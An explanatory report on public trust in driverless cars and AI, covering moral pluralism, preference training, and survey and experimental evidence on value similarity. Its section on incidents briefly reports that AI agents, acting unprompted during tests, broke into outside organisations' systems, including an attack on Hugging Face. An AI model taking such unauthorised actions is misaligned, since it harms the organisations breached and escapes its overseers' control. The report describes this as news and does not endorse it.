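# Public Trust in Autonomous Technology and Whether Plural Values Can Be Built into AI Systems

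## What do trust, moral pluralism and built-in values mean?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are a familiar example, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, are a newer one. Both have to act in some definite way towards people who disagree about morality. Some people hope the public will trust such machines if they can see their own values in the design. This hope rests on a psychological claim, that seeing their own values in a machine leads people to trust it, and on a claim about engineering and politics, that one machine can reflect the values of a divided public. Either claim could be true without the other.

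### Passing a cyclist

A driverless car passing a cyclist on a two-lane road may face traffic coming the other way. The more room it leaves the cyclist, the closer it comes to the oncoming cars.

The law partly settles how much room a car must give a cyclist. Section 21760 of the California Vehicle Code forbids drivers from passing a bicycle with less than three feet of clearance, and requires "due regard" for speed, weather, visibility and the width of the road. The City of Santa Barbara's leaflet *Giving Cyclists Space* (2026) advises drivers to change lanes if they can, to leave at least three feet if they cannot, and to leave more where possible. Human drivers judge the rest by feel, but a programmer has to supply a number or a procedure that yields one.

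Changing the distance a car leaves when it passes a bicycle moves risk from one person to another. A wide berth raises the chance of a head-on collision, while a narrow one puts the risk on the cyclist. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that the cyclist would suffer far more in a collision than the people inside the car. Waiting behind the bicycle until the road clears lowers both risks but takes longer, so someone has to decide how much delay is justified to avoid a small risk.

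In 2013 Google obtained a patent, Dolgov and Urmson's *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, on adjusting a car's position within its lane. Krügel and Uhl (2024) write in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that the patent allows for two policies. The car could protect itself by keeping away from a large vehicle, even if that means moving closer to a small one, or it could keep extra distance from vulnerable road users. A car between a lorry and a bicycle would drive closer to the bicycle under the first policy than under the second.

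Minimising collisions is one of several moral options for a driverless car. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car between two other road users, where the middle of the gap gave the lowest overall chance of a crash. When one neighbouring car held more people than the other, participants on average accepted a higher overall chance of a crash by moving away from the middle, towards the car with fewer people in it. The task was hypothetical, and participants had to assume that any crash would kill everyone involved.

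The rule "save the most lives" does not determine what to do either, because a person who cares only about lives still has to choose how to measure the risk. Krügel and Uhl compare a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first has the lower expected number of deaths (0.5 against 0.67), while the second has the lower chance that anyone dies.

### Trust in what?

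Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to what a system or its makers do, in the expectation that they will act well. The psychologists Malle and Ullman, whose definition appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), also define trust in terms of accepting vulnerability. They say the person who trusts expects some mix of performance (ability, reliability) and morality (honesty, integrity, benevolence).

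A passenger may be sure that a car can stay in its lane and still dislike how close it passes to bicycles. Some evidence suggests that people judge a machine's competence and its moral conduct separately. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019) reports an experiment with 798 participants in which a robot's behaviour improved or worsened on one of four qualities: reliability, capability, ethics or sincerity. The answers fitted two kinds of trust better than four, one covering reliability and capability and the other covering ethics and sincerity. A single survey question such as "do you trust driverless cars?" therefore combines at least two kinds of trust, and a display of good values might raise one without changing the other.

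Trusting the people behind a machine is different from trusting the machine. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust" in which people trust, or rely on, the technology and also trust its supplier. Passengers also have to trust regulators, since few can inspect a braking system themselves. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) compares people's relationship to AI partly with their relationship to other people and partly with their relationship to social systems and organisations.

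The political scientist Russell Hardin held that people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue and so treat the other party's interests as part of their own. Applied to companies, this account fits a carmaker and its customers fairly well, but it fits a cyclist sharing the road badly, because she has bought nothing and the carmaker has no relationship with her to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* raises the more general objection that wanting to keep a relationship going need not mean taking on all the interests that matter to the other party.

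The same entry calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. Something is trustworthy if it has the qualities that would justify trust, whether or not people trust it. Advertising can raise trust in a car without any change to its software, and a better sensor can make the car more trustworthy without anyone noticing. The sensible aim is what *Who to Trust, How and Why* calls calibrated trust, where people trust the technology as much as it deserves, so a design that made everybody trust a bad car would be a failure.

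### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. Annette Baier, who set the terms of this debate in 1986, argued that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. Someone who trusts can therefore be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies on a thing, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed when it fails. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes that AI systems are the wrong sort of thing to trust in this sense, because they have no goodwill towards anyone.

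*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by examining three accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotional states, and normative accounts require it to be able to bear responsibility. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes a form of reliance, not trust. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

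The best reply starts from ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and *Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics, argues that any theory on which all these people are confused must explain the confusion. That demand is fair but perhaps easy to meet, since people also call their cars stubborn without meaning it literally. Simion and Kelp also offer a positive theory. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which does not require goodwill. They derive a machine's obligations from its functions, which include both what its designer meant it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. This definition seems too broad, because a car designed to protect its passengers however much harm this does to others could fulfil its design function perfectly,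 yet a cyclist sharing the road with it would hardly call it trustworthy.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the broader, everyday sense of trust but grants that the sceptics have a point about treating machines as people. The everyday sense suits research on the public, because survey respondents answer questions about trusting cars without first settling the philosophical question. The sceptics' argument still has some practical importance, because if only people can betray, doubts about a car's moral conduct are largely doubts about whoever chose its settings.

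### Pluralism, disagreement and relativism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Its opponents are monists, such as utilitarians who hold that well-being is the only ultimate value and that friendship or honesty matter only as means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) credits Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, among others, with an argument for pluralism based on regret. A person can make the right choice and still reasonably regret what she gave up, which would be odd if the options differed only in how much of the same thing they offered. Monism is simpler, however, and pluralists find it harder to explain how people compare values that have no common measure.

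Moral disagreement means that people hold different moral views, for whatever reason. Disagreement and pluralism can each occur without the other. Two utilitarians who accept a single value can disagree about whether giving a cyclist a wide berth saves lives on balance. And a town of pluralists can agree that the cyclist's safety, the passengers' safety and a fair division of risk all matter, while each of them feels torn about the same overtaking manoeuvre.

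The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* distinguishes the empirical thesis that moral disagreements are deep and widespread from the metaethical thesis that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to some group. Pluralism does not entail the metaethical thesis. According to Weinstock's *Moral pluralism* (1998), pluralists, unlike relativists, hold that there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist designer can therefore reject outright the view that cyclists' lives count for nothing, whereas a relativist has no standard above the competing groups by which to reject it.

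A designer can want a machine to accommodate many moral views without being a value pluralist. The case for tolerating different value systems may rest on respect for people who disagree and, as the *Value Pluralism* entry points out, need not assume that values are plural. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) takes a political view of this kind and calls for AI systems to keep real conflicts of value visible in discussion instead of telling users what they already think.

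Pluralism creates a difficulty for machines when they have to act. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that a system can keep several values separate for a while by listing the options that cannot be improved on one value without losing on another. But to act, it must choose one of them, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or a human being to decide each case. The argument is strong in showing that nobody can put off the choice forever. It is weaker where it treats any ordering of plural values as illegitimate, because pluralists disagree about that. James Griffin, for one, denied that plural values must be incomparable. *Positive Alignment* (2026) concludes more moderately that where values fundamentally conflict, designing an AI system is a moral choice that no optimisation can replace.

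### Preferences, values and norms

A preference is what someone would choose from the available options. A value is something a person thinks makes an option better or worse, often for other people as well as herself. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects people or machines to follow. A commuter may prefer the quicker ride, value the lives of cyclists, and accept the norm that cars leave three feet when passing them.

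*Limits of trust in medical AI* distinguishes a prediction that someone will behave in a certain way from a normative expectation that they ought to. For example, most drivers on a given road may pass cyclists too closely even though they believe nobody should. A self-driving car trained only on recorded driving would learn to pass closely, but not that the drivers think it is wrong.

Preferences also depend on how researchers ask for them. Earlier studies that asked about unavoidable crashes suggested that people prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what. Krügel and Uhl asked about small risks in ordinary traffic and found people willing to accept a little more risk to themselves for the sake of others. A company that says it has built in "what people want" has to say which of these answers it used.

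### How values get into a system

The oldest way to build a value into a system is to write an explicit rule in its code. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a formula for the smallest safe sideways distance between two cars, based on their sideways speeds and assumptions about how soon and how hard they can correct. Anyone can check such a rule. How cautious it is depends on the assumptions, since assuming a slower reaction produces a wider gap.

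Values can also enter as weights in a planning program, the software that picks a car's path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would impose on every road user, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then takes the path with the lowest total score. Separate terms in the score represent overall risk, equal treatment, priority for the worst-off, and responsibility for creating the danger. A fifth principle, a maximum acceptable risk, rules out some paths unless no better one exists. A person has to set the weight of each term. Geisslinger and colleagues left that choice to a future "social consensus" and used equal weights in their simulations, which is also a moral position.

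Developers of language models, the systems behind AI assistants, rely heavily on preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, and it gives every answer A a score r(A). They usually assume that a rater picks A over another answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

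The values in this process come from the raters' choices and the instructions they received, and nobody has to write them down. The basic method also gives each option only one score for everybody. If 60 per cent of the choices favour A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. The gap is the same whether every rater was nearly undecided or a firm majority disagreed with a firm minority.

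A model specification is a written statement of how a language model should behave, and some developers call theirs a constitution. Developers have to train the model to follow the text, for instance by having it criticise and rewrite its own answers in light of the written principles and then training it on the rewritten answers. Outsiders can read and dispute a published specification, which they cannot do with a table of reward scores. But *The Specification Trap* objects that written principles still have to be applied to cases. At that point, values must again be weighed against each other. For example, an instruction to be honest and kind does not settle what to do when the honest answer is unkind.

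Whichever method developers use, they are choosing on behalf of other people. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we can sensibly ask whether a system is aligned enough with human values, for whom, and with what trade-offs, but not whether it is "aligned" in the abstract. A cyclist and a passenger may give different answers about the same self-driving car.

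### Four claims

The hope that built-in values will earn public trust depends on four claims. Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. Visible shared values raise trust. Some philosophers make an expectation of shared values part of what trust is, and *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites earlier work in which users put more trust in AI agents whose values seemed close to their own. A good safety record might matter more. It is also possible to raise trust by flattering each user's opinions, which would make the system no more trustworthy.

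2. Shared norms exist, and researchers can find them. People with different values can accept the same rule: a utilitarian, a devout Christian and a motorist afraid of a fine may all support three feet. The danger is that agreement holds only while the rule stays vague. Nearly everyone is for giving cyclists enough room until somebody asks how much is enough.

3. Where agreement runs out, there is a fair way to combine differing views. Henselmans, Libert, Pier van Gosliga and Zwart deny this for any single system that serves several parties, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). Work on pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems that represent or serve several value systems, looks for ways round the problem, for example by letting different groups set their own targets. That is easier with a chat assistant than with a car, which has one position on a road that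 everybody shares.

4. Developers can make the result govern what the system does. A rule that the public has agreed on may still fail to reach the machine's behaviour, because training did not take or because the machine lacked the information to apply it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* gives the example of a cyclist who approaches from the side, where the car's perception is poor. However much weight the planner puts on her safety, it can do little for her until the sensors pick her up.

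## How much do people trust autonomous technology, and what changes their minds?

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Seventy-one per cent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 5 per cent had ridden in one. Surveys like this one measure unease fairly well, but they are much less reliable for identifying its causes, and even less so for determining whether a car's moral priorities affect it.

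### Comfort, willingness and trust

Survey answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Pew asked how comfortable people would be. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked whether they would want to ride if they had the chance, and a nervous but curious person can say yes to that. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala (2026) of Arizona State University used a five-point scale and specified riding alone. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* compared nations, and Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* printed the country figures. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) made the widest comparison in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, using the International Social Survey Programme, a joint project of national research institutes.

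| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala | 8,567 US adults, February–March 2026 | Comfort riding alone | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| YouGov, United States | 1,112 adult citizens, 1–5 May 2026 | Would you want to ride in one? | 32% would, 4% already have, 55% would not |
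| YouGov, eight countries | National samples | Comfort riding in a self-driving car | Uncomfortable: Britain 73%, US 63%, Singapore 44% |
| Bautista and colleagues | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries, late 2022 to early 2026 | Comfort on a scale from 0 to 10 | 57% chose 0 to 3 |

Auto Express describes the British figure as discomfort with driverless cars "being allowed on UK roads", but its table is about riding in one. The difference matters because a person can refuse to ride in a driverless car and still think others should be free to.

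Few of these surveys use the word "trust". When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults how much they would trust a driverless taxi, 22 per cent said a great deal or a fair amount and 74 per cent said not very much or not at all. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,000 British adults the same question, and 79 per cent expressed little or no trust. These results are close to the ones for comfort, but only a survey that asked the same people both questions could show whether they mean the same thing by trust and comfort.

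Bautista and colleagues estimate that only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes lies between countries. The figure would be zero if every country had the same mix of views, and 100 per cent if everyone within each country agreed. Some of the variation within countries must be noise, because a person who picks 3 one day may pick 4 another, which is enough to leave the "uncomfortable" group. Even so, a carmaker that adjusted its cars to each country's average opinion would not resolve most of the disagreement, which is among people who use the same roads.

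It is unclear whether Americans are warming to autonomous vehicles. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* bases its headline on a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers. According to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, Cox found that familiarity with autonomous vehicles rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent. This doesn't show that trust rose, because people can be familiar with something they distrust.

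YouGov provides better evidence because it repeated a question. Its *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025, and by May 2026 the share was 32 per cent. The two polls had margins of error of 3.7 and 3.9 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 5.4 points (√(3.7² + 3.9²)). The 7-point rise is therefore probably real, but it is small. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), published in June, reports that awareness has grown without a matching growth in confidence.

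### Does riding in one produce trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found that 72 per cent of riders and 21 per cent of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone.

People who already trust self-driving cars are more likely to choose to ride in them, and this alone could explain why riders in Batur and Pendyala's figures were more comfortable than non-riders. Seven per cent of adults had ridden, and 72 per cent of them were comfortable, compared with 21 per cent of non-riders. Comfortable riders therefore made up about 5 per cent of all adults (0.07 × 0.72), and comfortable non-riders about 19.5 per cent (0.93 × 0.21). If a ride never changed anyone's mind, these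 numbers would mean that about one in five comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with about one in forty of the rest, which is plausible.

Riders also tended to be younger and better educated than other people. In the same survey, 12.8 per cent of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1 per cent had ridden, compared with 3.1 per cent of those with some college education or an associate degree. Younger, richer and better-educated people were also more comfortable with the cars. Batur and Pendyala found that experience was the strongest predictor of comfort, but this doesn't show that riding made people more comfortable.

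Marketplace reports that 83 per cent of riders surveyed by Cox said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride. This is some evidence that riding changes minds, because riders were describing a change in their own views, but people remember their earlier opinions badly. Cox's riders may also be an unusual group. Scripps News reports that they make up 18 per cent of Americans, while Pew, YouGov, and Batur and Pendyala all found between 4 and 7 per cent.

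Surveys of AI users show a similar gap. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 34 per cent of Britons who use AI daily have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, against 76 per cent of those who never use it. Among people who used AI and then stopped, 69 per cent have an unfavourable opinion. Looking only at current users leaves these people out, which makes experience seem better for trust than it is.

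In the United States, AI use has grown without any growth in trust. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in 2026. The share using AI tools for research had risen from 37 to 51 per cent since April 2025, but the share who trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time had hardly moved, at 21 per cent. New users may have gained trust while others lost it, but if using AI generally made people much more trusting, overall trust should have risen.

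Comparing cities also leaves it unclear whether living among self-driving cars makes people view them more favourably. In San Francisco, where robotaxis are common, a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported in Mass Transit, found that 42 per cent called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18 per cent reacted negatively and 39 per cent had mixed feelings. In London, operators did not receive their first licences until August 2026. A June survey of 1,053 residents, reported by the London Assembly (2026), found that 42 per cent opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 per cent supported them. Exposure to the cars may well have made opinion in San Francisco more favourable, but the two polls asked different questions, and the city had an unusual relationship with new technology long before robotaxis arrived.

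A convincing test would offer free rides to randomly chosen people and compare how their views changed with how views changed among people who received no offer. On present evidence, a good ride probably raises confidence in the car, but the gap between riders and non-riders does not measure by how much.

Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and three-quarters wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were as likely to want both as people who had not. Even if experience persuades people that the cars work, it may not persuade them to leave the decisions to the operators.

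### Safety, jobs and who gains

Safety is the most obvious worry. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 65 per cent of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7 per cent thought the reverse. Sixty-one per cent thought the human-driven car was safer for pedestrians at a crossing, and 11 per cent thought the driverless car was. Thirty-four per cent expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, while 21 per cent expected a decrease.

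Marketplace reports that 64 per cent of Cox's respondents who had never taken a robotaxi wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Londoners worried most about how autonomous vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48 per cent), followed by road danger in general (41 per cent) and system failure (39 per cent). An average crash rate does not directly show how a vehicle handles emergencies, which may be one reason good safety statistics persuade fewer people than engineers expect.

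In some surveys, people are about as concerned about jobs as about safety. When YouGov listed possible disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59 per cent of Americans selected job losses for human drivers, and the same share selected technical malfunctions. In the eight-country poll, more than 60 per cent of Britons expected a bad effect on jobs, according to Auto Express.

The most detailed study of these economic worries comes from the University of California San Diego, where Behram Wali and his colleagues analysed answers from 4,631 members of Pew's survey panel. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* reports that about 85 per cent expected job losses, 46 per cent expected a wider gap between high and low incomes, and 62 per cent would probably or definitely not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. The study appeared in 2026, but Newsmax's *Most Americans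 Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) dates the survey to late 2021. The figures therefore describe expectations from before robotaxis arrived in most American cities, when far fewer people had seen one.

Wali concludes that willingness to ride is "directly tied" to fears about jobs and inequality, but people with more education and income were both more willing to ride and more likely to think that the technology would worsen inequality and disrupt jobs. They apparently expected the harm to fall on other people. Willingness to ride is therefore a poor guide to whether someone thinks the technology's arrival is fair, although within each income group, the people who worry may still be the ones who avoid riding.

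Fears about AI and work in general are just as common. Bautista and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of adults across the 29 countries worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years, ranging from 43 per cent in Finland to 82 per cent in the Philippines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development.

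Better driving would not ease these worries. A taxi driver may accept that the software brakes sooner than she does, and even approve of how much room it gives cyclists, but still expect to lose her livelihood.

### The companies and their regulators

Only 5 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. Forty-seven per cent said they were not, and nearly half took neither view. Hardin judges trustworthiness by whose interests the other party serves, and by that standard very few Americans see the AI industry as trustworthy.

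Trust in a company depends on what it is trusted to do. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a survey of 1,566 registered US voters on 2–4 May 2026. Fifty-four per cent named Google as the company they trusted most for online search, but only 10 per cent chose it from a list of eight as the company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. That was the highest score of the eight, and 59 per cent chose none or were unsure. Veleonis advises clients on public opinion and so has an interest in finding a trust problem, but that does not easily explain the gap between Google's two scores.

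TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports on a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. The survey asked whether they trusted each of nine AI industry figures to act responsibly on AI. For each figure, between 65 and 81 per cent said no.

In a German study of 2,661 people, acceptance of an algorithm depended more on trust in the organisation using it, and on the importance of the problem it was meant to solve, than on how well it performed. Accepting a system is not quite the same as trusting it, since people also accept things they feel they cannot avoid. Still, the finding fits the way most people have to judge technology, because they can seldom check an error rate but usually have an opinion of the police, the hospital or the car company. In a June 2026 survey of Londoners, just 17 per cent trusted the operators of autonomous vehicles a great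 deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse personal data.

Attitudes to technology companies vary more between some countries than attitudes to self-driving cars do. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in these companies fell by 3 points worldwide, according to the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm. Trust was about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap was even larger for AI companies. Jones links the Chinese figure to state control of information and the press. Bautista and colleagues found only small differences between the 29 countries they studied, but China was not one of them, so their finding does not conflict with Edelman's.

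A general index of trust can be misleading. The country charts in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) place Japan among the countries least likely to agree with statements about AI, but Bautista and colleagues found the Japanese consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. The AI Index statements cover nervousness as well as trust and excitement, so Japan's low scores may partly reflect a reluctance to agree with survey statements of any kind.

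Trust in regulators might make up for distrust of companies. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May 2026. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the European Union. The EU came first in 2025, but in a different set of 25 countries, so the results do not show a swing towards China.

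People's trust in a country to regulate AI seems to depend more on their general feelings about that country than on any knowledge of its rules. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57 per cent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. People can also want rules without trusting the people who would write them. In the Veleonis survey, 58 per cent of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, and 83 per cent distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly.

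### When something goes wrong

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits in California partly because of what it told officials after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's first public accounts described the collision but left out the dragging. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the video in meetings, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, and had not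 pointed out the dragging. The firm found no deliberate attempt to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. A month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

Regulators might have suspended Cruise's permits for a time over the crash alone. The incomplete account made things worse because regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about a crash, and they could no longer rely on Cruise. In the terms of the earlier experiment on robots, Cruise lost trust in both its reliability and its sincerity. The loss is clearest among officials. The affair may have lowered public support in San Francisco, but supporters of self-driving cars still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one in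 the Chronicle's 2026 poll.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to an Anadolu Agency report at the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations.

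Opinion polls do not yet show how far these events changed public trust. The Veleonis survey found widespread distrust in May, before the breaches became known. CNBC and Generation Lab found it in August, but only among 18- to 34-year-olds and with different questions. TechRadar reported in October that 59 per cent of people in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. Its article *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* describes a Censuswide survey of 2,000 British adults, in which 34 per cent said they would not be comfortable with AI having any control over their lives. To show a fall in trust, pollsters would have to ask the same population the same question before and after July, and none of these surveys did that.

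On 25 September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked Britons about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. This is the closest survey question to trust in autonomous technology, but it doesn't separately measure concern about what agents do unprompted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not following a hacker's orders, and a respondent could trust companies to stop criminals from using their models while still worrying about agents acting on their own.

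### What the surveys ask about morality

Few surveys ask about moral values, and when they do, the result depends heavily on the form of the question. Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports that in most of the European countries surveyed by the insurer Allianz, 71 per cent had concerns about the ability of autonomous vehicles to make ethical decisions in critical situations. In an October 2025 British survey reported in GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars*, 10 per cent named ethical dilemmas in emergencies as a concern, while nearly a quarter named safety as their biggest fear. Allianz's respondents could choose every concern on the list, whereas the British figures look more like a ranking of ethics against crashes, hacking and insurance. Both results can be accurate if most people have moral doubts about the cars but few consider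 those doubts their main concern.

People who worry about a car's "ethical decisions" can also mean different things. One person may think that software cannot recognise a moral problem, and another may think that the company will choose the wrong priorities. Showing people that the car shares their values might reassure the second person, but it does not address the first person's doubt about the car's competence. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) is similarly ambiguous, because a rating of trustworthiness "in general" does not separate honesty from ability.

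Political allegiance is the closest most of these polls come to measuring values, and its effect varies by place. In San Francisco, 25 per cent of self-described progressives favoured self-driving cars and 30 per cent opposed them, while moderates favoured them by 54 per cent to 10. Across the United States, YouGov found little difference in May 2026, with 31 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans enthusiastic. San Francisco's split may not be about how the cars behave. The city's former transport chief, Jeffrey Tumlin, attributed progressives' suspicion to the threat to drivers' jobs, and the consultant Brad Templeton suggested mistrust of corporations or dislike of AI.

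A survey could address the question more directly by asking the same people what priorities they want a car to have, which ones they believe it has, and how much they trust it. A link between the answers would still not show which came first, because people who like a car may assume it shares their values. Experiments that vary the car's values deal with that problem better. Many respondents may also have no settled answer. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), based on polling in Britain in April, found that many people had not yet formed a view on some of the wider questions the technology raises.

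## Do people trust a machine more when it shares their values or when they had a say in it?

A few teams have tried to control which values a machine displays and then measured how much people trust it. Most of their results suggest that people trust a machine more when they see its values as closer to their own, which researchers call value similarity, but the studies mostly used small samples and imagined situations. Other researchers have studied whether people trust a system more when the public helps to design it. Their results depend heavily on whether they asked people who took part in the design or people who did not.

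### Why shared values might matter

The idea that people trust those who share their values comes from research on hazards such as nuclear power. Most people can't assess these risks themselves, so they have to decide whose assessment to accept. The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people do this by judging whether those in charge share their values. Only "salient" values count, meaning the ones a person considers relevant to the matter at hand. For example, sharing her dentist's love of opera gives a patient no more reason to trust him about X-rays.

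In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They tested a model in which shared values produce trust in the people responsible for a technology, and that trust makes the benefits look larger and the risks smaller. The model fitted the students' answers very well, but a survey taken at a single moment cannot rule out that causation runs the other way. A student who already thinks nuclear power is safe may conclude that the people running it are sensible and share her values.

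In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) notes that researchers have often questioned how important trust is, and argues that the form of trust people rely on in a given situation also matters. Risk researchers commonly distinguish trust, which is based on values and intentions, from confidence, which is based on past performance. Most airline passengers have confidence in aircraft without knowing what Boeing's engineers value. If people come to rely on driverless cars in the same way, shared values may matter most in the early years, when few people have past performance to judge by.

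### Advisers with matching values

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, asked 89 people aged 22 to 32 to imagine rescuing a hostage with the help of five AI agents. Participants first filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten values, such as security, benevolence and achievement. The researchers gave one agent the participant's two top-ranked values, another agent the next two, and so on. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice that expressed its values. An agent that stood for security and self-direction, for instance, said to hand the kidnapper to the police but let the participant choose the equipment.

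Participants trusted agents more when they rated the agents' values as closer to their own. The correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust. More than 72 per cent of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest on similarity and trust.

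This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attempt to control the agents' values failed. Participants felt closer to the agents built from their second and third pairs of values than to the one built from their top pair, so the researchers correlated the ratings instead of comparing the five agents. That approach has the same problem as the Zürich survey, since someone who liked a piece of advice could have rated the agent that gave it highly on both trust and similarity.

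Among participants who felt closer to the second agent, the two top-ranked values were often self-direction and universalism, which have little to do with a hostage rescue. Security was often among the next two. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that designers should look for the values that matter in a given context, which fits Earle and Cvetkovich's emphasis on salience. For example, a carmaker that surveyed its customers' general values might learn very little about how they want a car to overtake a bicycle.

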